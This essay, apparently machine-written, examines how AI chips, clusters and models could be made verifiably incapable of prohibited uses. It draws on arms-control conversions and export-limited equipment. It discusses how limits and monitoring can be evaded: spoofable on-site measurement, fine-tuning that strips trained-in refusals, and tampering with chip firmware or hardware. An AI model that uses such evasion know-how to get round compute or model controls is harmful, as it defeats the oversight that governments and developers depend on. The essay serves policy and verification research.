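# Building AI Hardware and Models to Be Verifiably Incapable of Prohibited Uses

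## What it means for a chip or a model to be verifiably incapable

A chip or model is verifiably incapable of a prohibited use if it is built so that it cannot be used that way and an outside party can check this. The idea comes from arms control, where treaties let states keep a weapon system if they altered it so that it could no longer perform a banned mission and the other side could confirm the change. AI policy researchers have proposed similar limits for the specialised chips used to build and run AI systems, for clusters of those chips, and for AI models themselves. These limits would let owners keep valuable technology while giving their rivals less reason to fear it.

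An AI company might tell a foreign government that one of its data centres answers customers' questions and cannot train a large new model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) presents a small-scale version of the evidence such a company might offer. The experiment measured traffic between two connected machines with two AI chips each. The link carried about one gigabyte per second while the machines trained a model together, and an average of about ten kilobytes per second, some 100,000 times less, while they answered requests. Capping the link between those two rates, called an interconnect limit, would leave the service running but make joint training hopelessly slow.

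The gap is enormous, but the foreign government still has no reason to believe the company. In the prototype, the measuring software ran on the inspected party's own machines, an arrangement Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable". A sceptical official would ask whether the cap covers every cable, whether a technician could remove it over a weekend, and whether the company could train something dangerous on just the chips at one end of the link. In computer security, the party making a claim is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to both companies and governments.

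### Chips, weights and two kinds of computation

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI efficiently. Nvidia's H100 is a common example. The chip and its memory sit on a circuit board, and a server holds several of these boards. Many linked servers form a cluster, which a data centre houses and powers. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" only for work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. In early 2025, developers of the leading models were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips.

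A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what it does. Training is the computation that sets them. The chips run the model on a batch of data, measure the error in its output, and calculate a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. They then adjust all the weights slightly and start again. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains. To finish in that time, a company runs many copies of the model side by side on different data, and the copies have to pool their gradients after each step, which creates traffic between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate the amount for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradients come to 1.34 terabytes per step.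 With a step every ten seconds, each group of chips must send about 130 gigabytes a second and receive the same amount.

Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. During inference, the copies have nothing to exchange with each other. Each takes in a request and returns an answer as tokens, which are fragments of words. For a group of 72 chips, the same kind of estimate puts this traffic at about 1.4 megabytes a second.

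The number of chips differs just as sharply. Barnett (2026), who wants governments to keep open the option of halting AI development, writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Most hardware proposals aim at training because that many chips are hard to hide, unlike a handful.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It can add abilities or restore ones that the developer removed, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that it takes under 1 percent of the original computation. Who can do it depends on who holds the weights. With closed weights, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and gives customers access through an interface, where it can filter inputs and outputs. With open weights, anyone can download the file and change it, and nobody can recall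 the copies.

Firmware is the low-level software, supplied by the manufacturer, that controls a chip. Many chips load firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, which prevents unapproved firmware from running. This makes firmware a natural place to restrict a chip whose circuits could do more.

### Promise, monitoring and incapacity

The easiest assurance for the company to give is a promise: the data centre could train a large model, but the company will not do it. A refusal that a developer has trained into a model is the same kind of assurance, because the model declines to help with a pathogen, say, while the knowledge stays in its weights. Researchers have tried to make such safeguards resist tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo them. As long as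 the weights are closed, outsiders can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers this as a service, and the developer can screen their data or turn them away. Once the weights are open, anyone who objects to the refusal can remove it.

Monitoring leaves the company able to break the rule but tries to ensure that the rival would notice. In Shavit's design, firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, the company keeps a record of each training run, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots match the records. More recent schemes work from outside the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.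 *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses an electricity meter and assumes that the operator may be disguising the load, but its power traces come from a mathematical model because real ones were not available.

All of this works against what Shavit calls a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it can keep looking honest. Cameras will not deter a government that has decided to leave an agreement, because it no longer needs to look honest.

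According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator can show either that its computing power is incapable of a large training run or that it is not using it for one. Showing incapacity, where it succeeds, saves a great deal of work. Baker and colleagues point out that if some chips sit in small fixed groups that are impractical for training, a verifier who cares only about training can concentrate on the rest. For the chips in those groups, nobody has to read the company's code or learn what its customers asked.

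The line between incapability and monitoring is not sharp. Scher and Thiergart would use specialised networking equipment to enforce a group of chips' interconnect limit, and security cameras and physical inspections to make sure that nobody changes the equipment. The chips are incapable of prohibited uses only in their present arrangement, so somebody has to monitor that arrangement. Most proposals for AI hardware similarly combine built-in limits with monitoring. The built-in limit makes monitoring simpler and delays prohibited use if monitoring stops.

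For models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes three safeguards. A developer can constrain access to an ability, for instance with a program that screens requests; remove the ability after the main training (unlearning); or prevent it from forming by leaving the relevant material out of the training data (data filtering). Screening leaves the ability in the model. Unlearning and data filtering both aim to make the model incapable, but their success differs greatly.

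### Four questions for any proposed limit

A claim of verifiable incapacity depends on the answers to four questions. Does the limit block the prohibited use? Does it leave permitted uses intact? Can an outsider confirm it? How long would the limit take to undo, and how much would that cost?

Blocking is rarely complete. An interconnect limit affects training that pools gradients across many groups of chips, but not training small enough to fit inside one group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that the limit may do much less against reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because most of that work is inference. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biological-threat material out of models' training data. The resulting models lacked the knowledge on their own, but could still use it when someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool might.

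It is easy to design a limit that blocks all uses, but harder to design one that blocks only the prohibited ones. Barnett mentions, as a last resort, powering chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would forfeit the hardware's economic value. Scher and Thiergart worried that a cap tight enough to stop training might also rule out generating images or video. In a small test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, not far below their proposed cap of one megabyte.

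Limits on chips are easier to confirm than limits on models. Inspectors can count chips and look at cables. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and location of computing power among the things that verifiers can check now or soon. It also judges that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove anything to another party. Models are also easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and Barnett argues that a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it. A state that presents a weakened model for inspection has the same problem, because testing one file gives no information about an unweakened copy in another building.

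The useful measure of how hard a limit is to undo is breakout time, the time it takes to remove the limit and regain the prohibited capability. The sources disagree about how much is enough. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which proposes a compliance processor on each AI device, sets the strictest standard. It requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device. Scher and Thiergart ask that violation become several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. Against a state, Ansari would require only that tampering leave evidence inspectors can later find. Ansari's standard seems the most attainable of the three, but it is a standard for monitoring and does not delay a party that is willing to be caught.

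A limit can also become ineffective as algorithms improve, even if no one tampers with it. Barnett collects estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a limit slows a prohibited run a hundredfold and never tightens, progress at the lower rate offsets the slowdown in a little over four years, and progress at the higher rate does so in a little over one. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) describes how governments then face a growing number of actors with a private reason to acquire a capability, as the cost of reproducing it falls.

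### What the proposals would prohibit

Three prohibited uses recur, and each points to a different object.

Proposed treaties usually target large training runs. Under the agreement that Barnett analyses, states would ban training above a set amount of computation, move AI chips into monitored data centres, and keep running existing models. The limits would apply to the speed, number or connections of chips and clusters. Size is a crude criterion, and Scher and Thiergart admit that they use it as a proxy for danger. Hardware is not a much better criterion. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same machines and differ at most in code and data. He compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured.

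Export controls prohibit particular buyers from using chips, whatever they compute, and two proposals would enforce them on each individual chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating without up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) would do this with firmware alone, on chips that already have common security features, and accepts that physical attacks could defeat it. A regulator could also withhold licences from an unapproved training run, so licensing can restrict both who uses a chip and what it is used for. The chip's ability to operate then depends on a condition that someone other than its user controls.

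The inability to help with biological or chemical weapons has to be built into a model's weights, because a user who wants such help needs only to run the model on a few chips, far fewer than a cap on cluster size would restrict. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes two biological models whose developers have already acted on this by filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

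These limits cannot replace one another. Someone with enough chips can train a new model instead of using a weakened one, and a capped cluster can still run a dangerous model.

### Who might try to undo a limit

CNAS follows computer security convention in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to escape a regulation. What an adversary can do depends on its money, its access to the hardware, and whether it cares about being caught.

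A customer who bought a chip lawfully and wants to get more out of it, or to avoid a fee, will mostly look for weaknesses in software. Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with such customers. A regulated company has more engineers and more to gain, but inspectors can visit its premises and it has a reputation for compliance to protect. This makes it what Shavit calls a covert adversary. CNAS thinks tamper-evident hardware, which is permanently marked by any interference, may be enough to protect against such a company.

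Chips that reach smugglers and their clients need tamper-proof protection, which must withstand an attack or disable the chip. Signs of tampering do not deter these users because no inspector will ever see the chip. Ansari expects well-funded groups in permissive jurisdictions to manage selective physical attacks with commercially available equipment.

The hardest case is a state with physical possession of the chips. Scher and Thiergart assume one that is prepared to spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. Ansari points out, in the defenders' favour, that laboratory attacks on single chips do not scale to thousands of them, but warns that a hidden weakness introduced during design or manufacture would affect every chip in a production run. Experts disagree widely on whether hardware can withstand this adversary. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging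 from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

With open weights, these distinctions mostly disappear. Everyone who downloads the file has full possession of it and can make as many attempts as they like in private. A student differs from a state only in the computing power, data and skill available for fine-tuning.

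## How arms control treaties converted weapons and checked the result

In nuclear arms control, the usual adversary is a state that owns the hardware and can work on it in private. American and Soviet negotiators, and later Russian ones, spent decades deciding how to alter bombers and missile launchers to rule out nuclear use, a process they called conversion. Governments have since reversed some conversions and prepared to reverse others, so there is a record of how long such limits last and what it takes to remove them.

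### SALT II's rule for aircraft

*SALT II* (1979), formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling later to 2,250. Each government would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellite photographs. Aircraft were hard to check this way because the Soviet Union used the Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bison, both as a bomber and as a tanker that refuelled other aircraft, and a photograph does not show which role a plane has been assigned.

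The negotiators therefore counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber, whatever its owner used it for, unless it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify the difference by national technical means. The difference also had to affect the aircraft's ability to perform that mission, so a missing bomb bay would plausibly qualify but a new coat of paint would not.

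One provision applied the rule to the Soviet Union's 31 existing Myasishchev tankers. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the Soviet Union had to give them differences showing that they could not do a bomber's work. The aircraft already served as tankers, so the task was largely to make their limits visible. The United States never ratified the treaty, so the deadline never arrived, although both governments said for some years that they would respect the treaty's limits.

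The negotiators accepted weaker distinctions in two cases. They exempted the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter derived from the Tupolev-95 bomber, by name, agreeing to treat it in its current configuration as a different type of aircraft without setting a precedent. For existing heavy bombers, the treaty required only "externally observable differences", with no link to function, between those that carried long-range cruise missiles and those that did not. The United States later added rounded fairings at the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles. The fairings served only as labels and neither helped nor hindered carrying a missile. A government could have cheated by leaving them off, but if it were caught flying an unlabelled missile carrier, it would have had trouble explaining that as a mistake.

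Other articles dealt with the risk that converted weapons would be changed back. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what those satellites monitored. A weapon stayed in the count until its owner dismantled it, destroyed it or otherwise removed it from the count by procedures both sides had agreed on. A bomber converted to carry long-range cruise missiles came under the limit on such aircraft as soon as it left the workshop.

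### New START: 56 missile tubes and 41 bombers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was less strict about procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total by February 2018, with bombers counted as launchers. Each side could meet the limits by destroying or converting launchers. Under the treaty's Protocol, a launcher or bomber no longer counted once its owner had made it "incapable of employing" long-range missiles or, for bombers, nuclear armaments.

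Conversion suited the United States, which wanted to keep all 14 of its Ohio-class missile submarines and keep using its B-52H bombers for conventional bombing. The Navy deactivated four of the original 24 missile tubes on each submarine, or 56 in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*. Pavel Podvig, who writes the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, asked about the work in 2018. As he understood it, the Navy removed the gas generators, which eject the missiles from the tubes, and bolted the tube covers shut.

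The changes to the bombers were smaller, and all of them were inside the aircraft. Russian officials described them in a 2018 letter of complaint, quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Air Force had removed the switch that enables nuclear codes and its connection box, fitted a plate to keep the switch from being reinstalled, and removed or capped the associated cabling.

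Before the work began, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Air Force Global Strike Command, said that a box visible from outside would show which bombers the Air Force had modified, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. TWZ describes a different marker, a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage of the bombers that can still carry nuclear weapons. An observer can use either feature to identify which group an aircraft is supposed to belong to, but not to check the wiring that the conversion changed.

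Russia announced in February 2018 that it had met the treaty's limits, and complained in the same statement that the United States had converted launchers and bombers in a way it could not confirm. Its Foreign Ministry later put the numbers at 56 Trident launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. American sources count 30 converted bombers in the active fleet, so the Russian figure probably includes aircraft in storage. The 97 systems Russia disputed equal about 12 percent of the 800 launchers the treaty allowed. The United States had reduced its forces only to about that ceiling, so counting the disputed systems would have put it in breach.

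According to Podvig, the United States replied that New START did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible. The United States did not dispute that it could undo them. While the treaty lasted, Russia could send inspectors to check that the tubes were still disabled.

Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point. The Protocol required each side to carry out conversions so that "the other Party can confirm the results of the conversion". If the procedure was ambiguous, the converting side had to demonstrate it, but the text did not require the demonstration to convince the other side. He argued that a tube that could launch missiles again after some refitting was better described as an empty launcher, which still counts under the treaty. If the Americans wanted the tubes excluded from the count, he wrote, they should fill them with concrete or do something similar.

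Podvig corrected himself on 18 April 2018, after a reader pointed him to a later part of the Protocol. That part lists procedures for converting submarine launch tubes, including making the tube too small for a missile and removing the gas generator, and lets the owner use any one of them. The Navy had therefore used a listed method. Podvig conceded that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought, but maintained that "there is still a point there".

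The correction shows that the Navy followed the Protocol's list, which answers the charge that the United States had invented its own procedure. But the Protocol also required that Russia be able to confirm the result, and the correction does not show that it could. The drafters seem to have assumed that any listed procedure would satisfy the other side, and they left no way to settle the matter if it did not.

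Cost explains some of this. In replies to readers, Podvig recalled that the negotiators had wanted conversion to be simple and inexpensive, and that Russia itself had complained about the expense of conversion and elimination under START, the earlier treaty. Russia later objected to one of the cheap procedures it had asked for. One reader added that the tubes for one Russian submarine missile have no gas generator, so a rule that names this component means little for them. A requirement that both sides agree on procedures, as in SALT II, might have caught such problems earlier, but it would have taken more negotiation.

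Podvig thought bombers were harder than submarines to convert permanently. As he understood it, the important component is a socket that connects a weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft. It is harder to verify that the equipment itself is absent, and no bomber conversion is truly irreversible. He still found this more acceptable for bombers than for submarines, because there are other ways to judge whether a bomber has a nuclear mission and he saw none for a missile tube.

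The United States and Russia had a smaller dispute over four silos that the United States used for training and had stopped reporting. Russia argued that the Americans had simply renamed "silo training launchers", which the treaty counted. The Americans answered that the silos were replicas that could not launch a missile, which is much easier to defend than a claim that a real launch tube has lost that ability. Podvig mostly agreed with the Americans, but thought they owed an explanation because they had reported the same silos under START. He expected verification to be easy, and noted that one base had offered public tours of its training silo.

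In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they never issued it. By 2018 a senior Russian official, Vladimir Ermakov, was saying that Russia would discuss extending the treaty only if the United States returned to full compliance. The two sides extended it in February 2021 with the dispute unresolved. By then the American argument had lost its main support, because inspections had stopped in March 2020 due to the pandemic. They never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, so Russian inspectors could not check the bolts for almost six years before the treaty ended.

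### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Soon afterwards, Global Strike Command told TWZ that it had the capability and training to make every B-52 nuclear-capable again if the President ordered it. The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* notes that a law signed in December 2024 authorised the Air Force to reconvert the bombers once the treaty ended, though the law did not require it to.

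Restoring nuclear capability to all of the roughly 30 converted B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each, according to *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024). An official in the B-52 programme office told reporters in 2024 that the work was "relatively easy". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (2026) puts the programme to replace the B-52's engines at $19 billion, or about $250 million for each of the 76 aircraft, so undoing the treaty's limit would cost less than a thousandth as much per aircraft as the new engines.

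Time was a bigger constraint than money. The Air Force said that it could begin within a month of the treaty's end, as a bill then before Congress proposed, and expected to finish by 2029. Much of that time is due to the maintenance schedule, because the work would be done during depot visits, which the Air Force usually plans two years ahead. A government in a hurry could presumably call the bombers in sooner. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had objected in June 2024 that the work would be expensive and would disrupt the modernisation of the fleet. The Air Force estimate, which came out less than two months later, largely rebuts the objection about expense but not the one about disruption.

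By mid-2026 there was little sign that the Air Force had used its new freedom. In June the Arms Control Association, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reported that about 42 of the 76 B-52Hs were certified for nuclear roles. The submarine tubes had become a higher priority. A June 2025 draft of a spending bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) set aside $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes "to accept additional missiles", but barred committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty would end. If the sum covered all 56 tubes, it comes to about $1.1 million per tube, seven times the figure for a bomber.

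In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command still counted 20 tubes on each of the 14 boats, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). In July the same Senate committee asked for a briefing on progress in reopening the disabled tubes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) of the committee's defence bill. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a naval officer, still gave 20 working tubes per boat in October. The tubes appear to have stayed shut for at least several months after Congress and the Navy were free to reopen them.

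Some conversions have lasted much longer. During the 1990s the United States made its B-1B bombers conventional-only under START, and in April 2026 the Air Force general responsible for nuclear forces still described them as non-nuclear (*Statement of Lieutenant General Andrew J. Gebara, USAF*, 2026). That could change. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026) reports that a bill passed by the House would make the Air Force study whether it could restore the aircraft's nuclear role. The B-1B has gone without nuclear weapons for about three decades, through the expiry of one treaty and most of the life of another. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain that whole period, since the Air Force had other bombers for the nuclear mission and plenty of conventional work for the B-1B.

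### The battleship Hiei

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required far greater changes to the Japanese battleship *Hiei* than removing a switch from a bomber, yet those changes did not last.

The treaty required Britain, Japan and the United States to dispose of nine capital ships between them, but let each country keep one as a training vessel. An annex required the owner to disarm that ship by removing the side armour belt and the armoured conning tower, and keeping no more than three gun turrets. The owner also had to remove or wreck the torpedo tubes and enough boilers to limit the ship to 18 knots. Japan chose *Hiei* and removed one of its four turrets, the side armour and most of the boilers.

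These changes were well chosen. A battleship without side armour cannot safely face another battleship, and one limited to 18 knots cannot keep up with a fleet. Foreign naval attachés could count turrets and estimate speed without going aboard. *Hiei* was still useful for training, and Emperor Hirohito reviewed the fleet from its deck.

Japan let its naval treaty obligations lapse at the end of 1936. Its shipyards began rebuilding *Hiei* at about the same time. They restored the fourth turret and the armour, and installed new machinery that drove the ship at almost 30 knots, faster than the original. They finished in January 1940, so the breakout time was a little over three years. *Hiei* later escorted the aircraft carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

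The British and American ships converted the same way, *Iron Duke* and *Wyoming*, never returned to the battle line. All three conversions followed the same annex, so its text cannot explain the difference. Japan wanted another fast battleship and was prepared to pay for one. The conversion's value to rivals was the warning it gave. A battleship in a shipyard for three years is difficult to hide, and other navies could have started building in response.

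### Converted chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has stricter rules for factories. By default, states must destroy every plant that made chemical weapons. A state can ask to convert one to peaceful production only in exceptional cases of compelling need, and the other members must approve the request. Under New START, by contrast, the owner chose a procedure and the other side responded afterwards.

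The convention also requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that does not handle the most dangerous listed chemicals. The drafters recognised that a competent chemical engineer could misuse many ordinary factories, so they required conversion to remove the head start a former weapons plant would otherwise have, not to make misuse impossible. The state must destroy specialised equipment and eliminate the features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary ones, but it can keep standard equipment used across the industry.

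Inspection continues for ten years after the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) certifies a conversion. During that time, inspectors may enter the plant at any time, observe every area and activity, and take samples, and the state reports each year on what the plant does. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what checks should follow. Members declared 97 former production facilities and, by the OPCW's count, destroyed 74 and converted 23.

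These rules address both of Russia's complaints about the submarine tubes, since the other members approve the method in advance and inspectors can confirm the result for at least ten years. But the rules are intrusive and cover only a couple of dozen sites. It is far from clear that a state would accept the same access to every data centre, which is a problem for later proposals on inspecting AI hardware.

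### Launchers that differed in software

The weakest claim of incapacity among these cases concerned equipment that looked almost the same as equipment capable of the prohibited use. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and their launchers. It exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space.

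In 2016 the United States began operating an Aegis Ashore missile defence site in Romania, and it planned another in Poland. The interceptors sit in vertical launch cells that share components with the Mk 41, a launcher on American warships that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of the Tomahawk's range. Russia argued that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks too, and that the site therefore violated the treaty.

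The US State Department replied in a 2017 fact sheet that the launcher on land shared some structural components with the one at sea but lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch a Tomahawk. It added that the United States had never tested the land launcher with a banned missile. The treaty classified launchers partly by what states had tested them with, so this was a respectable legal argument, but it was poor evidence that the launcher could not fire a Tomahawk. Russia had to take the American account on trust, because none of the claimed differences shows up in a satellite photograph and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, long before the site opened.

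The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it launched a Tomahawk from the ground in California, using a Mk 41 launcher. The test shows that the United States could quickly build a land-based Tomahawk launcher from the Mk 41 once it wanted one, which was what mainly worried Russia. It does not prove that the Romanian cells could have fired the missile without modification, and the Pentagon said that the system tested was not Aegis Ashore.

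In early 2022, the United States offered to let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites in exchange for similar access to two Russian missile bases, according to a diplomatic document that *El País* published. Inspectors would have looked for missiles, which are large and hard to mistake, rather than judge whether a launcher's software could fire them. The offer replaced a claim that the launchers could not fire Tomahawks with monitoring to confirm that none were present. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and the inspections never took place.

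### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a theory of why some technologies are much harder to control than others. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses. They argue that this alone does not prevent agreement, and that what matters is how it affects the information states need from each other.

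They rate technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. States can check an agreement from a distance when distinguishability is high, but they need intrusive inspection or a great deal of intelligence when it is low. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a country's armed forces and its civilian economy. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing will also see others, such as military plans or commercial secrets.

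Either problem is manageable alone. If a technology is embedded everywhere but its military form is easy to recognise, states can check compliance without inspecting closely. If military and civilian forms look alike but sit in a few isolated facilities, states can let inspectors in without revealing much else. The theory predicts that agreements will be rarest where uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widely embedded, because the inspection needed to reassure one side would expose too much of the other.

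The conversion cases concern nuclear and conventional uses as often as military and civilian ones, but the same reasoning applies. SALT II's rule for tankers tried to make them distinguishable enough for satellites to check. The converted tubes on American submarines were hard to tell from working ones without close inspection, and they were on some of the most secret vessels in the US Navy. The chemical convention is harder to explain this way, since chemical equipment has many uses and the industry guards its trade secrets. It may have succeeded with former weapons plants because there were few of them and the states that owned them had already declared them.

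AI chips are in the worst position on both dimensions. Shavit observes that beneficial and criminal models need the same machines, so distinguishability is low, and the same kinds of chip serve armies, hospitals and advertising companies. Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict that a general agreement on the use of such chips will be very hard to reach. It also suggests that a built-in limit could help if it let an inspector recognise a limited chip or cluster without learning what it computes, because states would then have less to lose by letting the inspector in.

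### Visibility, removed parts and inspection

How easily an outsider can check a difference depends on what kind of difference it is. An outsider could see at a glance that *Hiei* was missing a turret. Checking the capped wires in a B-52 required access to the aircraft. Checking the software at Aegis Ashore would have required access and expertise, plus some assurance that the operator would not load a different version the next day. In AI hardware, the closest counterpart to the missing turret is a missing cable or component, and the closest to the Aegis Ashore claim is a firmware restriction. A visible difference helps a verifier confirm a limit only if it causes that limit. Labels such as the B-52G's fairings help a verifier count, but the verifier still has to trust whoever applied them.

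Removed parts can be put back, usually most easily by the owner, which has the drawings, the workforce and often the spares. Heavier alterations take longer to reverse. Japan needed a rebuild of about three years, whereas the Air Force expected to restore each bomber during routine maintenance. Destroying specialised equipment, as the chemical convention requires, removes the easiest way to restore the capability, but the state keeps its knowledge and industry. For chips, the question is whether the owner could replace the missing part or would need a new chip from a manufacturer that the other side can monitor.

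Inspectors have to keep checking any part of a conversion that can be reversed. The United States explicitly relied on continued inspection to defend its Trident conversions, and that defence became much weaker in March 2020, when the last inspectors went home. Technical limits built into ordinary exported goods, which have a longer commercial history than treaty conversions, usually have to work without inspectors.

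## Built-in limits on exported equipment and graphics cards

Governments control exports of sensitive goods largely through thresholds. A seller needs a licence for a product above a certain speed, precision or image rate but can ship a lesser one with little paperwork. Manufacturers therefore often build a second version, limited to just below the threshold. Officials rarely see the product again after export. Whether the limit lasts depends on where in the product the manufacturer built it and how much the buyer wants to remove it.

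### Navigation receivers

The same satellite navigation receiver could guide an airliner or a missile. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) controls, among other airborne receivers, those that can provide navigation information at more than 600 metres a second. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second. A ballistic missile's maximum range is roughly the square of its speed at engine cut-off divided by the acceleration of gravity, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. It therefore needs a speed of about 1,700 metres a second to fly 300 kilometres, the range at which many missile controls begin. A receiver that stops working above 600 metres a second would fail well before the missile's engine cut off.

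The speed limit does nothing about cruise missiles and long-range drones, many of which fly no faster than an airliner. The list instead controls any receiver that a manufacturer designed or modified for such drones. This rule is harder to check, because inspectors cannot measure a designer's intentions the way they can measure a receiver's top speed.

The receiver's firmware usually enforces the limit. It already calculates speed, and it stops reporting a position when the speed is too high. Older export rules also named an altitude of 18 kilometres, and a receiver needed a licence only if it worked beyond both limits. To be safe, some manufacturers made their receivers shut off beyond either limit. People who sent up weather instruments on balloons then lost track of them at 18 kilometres, although the balloons were moving far slower than a missile. The current British entry has no altitude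 limit.

Manufacturers mostly decide for themselves which side of the threshold a receiver falls on. The limit also affects only people who buy a finished receiver. Universities and hobbyists have written receiver software that runs on ordinary computers without the limit, so it probably does little to delay a state with a missile programme.

### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form images from heat, so they are useful to building inspectors and to soldiers at night. The British export control list exempts a large class of these cameras from one of its main controls if they produce no more than nine images a second (9 Hz). At that rate, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves about three metres between images, which makes it considerably harder to aim at but hardly affects someone looking for a leak in a wall. A US export rule published in the Federal Register (2009) similarly explains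 that a higher frame rate captures more detail about the path of a moving object.

The 9 Hz limit therefore affects the prohibited use directly, as SALT II required differences between aircraft to do. It is much harder to observe than those differences, because a slow camera and a fast one can look identical. In many cameras the limit is also only a setting. The 2009 rule began requiring a licence for software that can raise the frame rate above 9 Hz, because such software could bring already exported cameras up to the controlled level. The British list has a similar entry, and it also controls "codes or keys" that release extra performance in certain high-speed cameras relevant to nuclear weapons work. Such rules restrain companies that might sell an unlocking program, but not a buyer who can write one.

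Limits of this kind can be cheap to remove. In 2013, hobbyists used software alone to give a thermal camera that cost about $1,000 the image resolution of a model that cost several times as much. The case did not involve frame rate. The manufacturer had limited the resolution so that it could charge two prices, and it failed to protect the limit despite this strong commercial reason to do so.

American regulators restrict thermal cameras by user as well as by frame rate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls on these goods, requires a licence for certain military users to receive even 9 Hz cameras. *Certification for 9Hz Thermal Imaging Products*, a customer form from the large camera manufacturer Flir, tells buyers not to pass the cameras to armed forces, national police or intelligence agencies outside the United States and Canada without a licence.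 In 2024 BIS dropped the requirement for military users in a group of allied countries. Buyers of 9 Hz cameras thus promise to follow the restrictions, but the seller has few ways to check that they do.

The British list also describes stronger limits. It exempts some cameras built into cars if an "active mechanism" stops them from working outside the vehicle. Another exemption requires the camera's heat-sensing chip to stop working permanently if someone removes it. A buyer who defeats such a mechanism may have to repeat the work on every camera and will ruin some of them. But the entries prescribe no test, so a foreign government would have to rely on the manufacturer's claim that the mechanism works.

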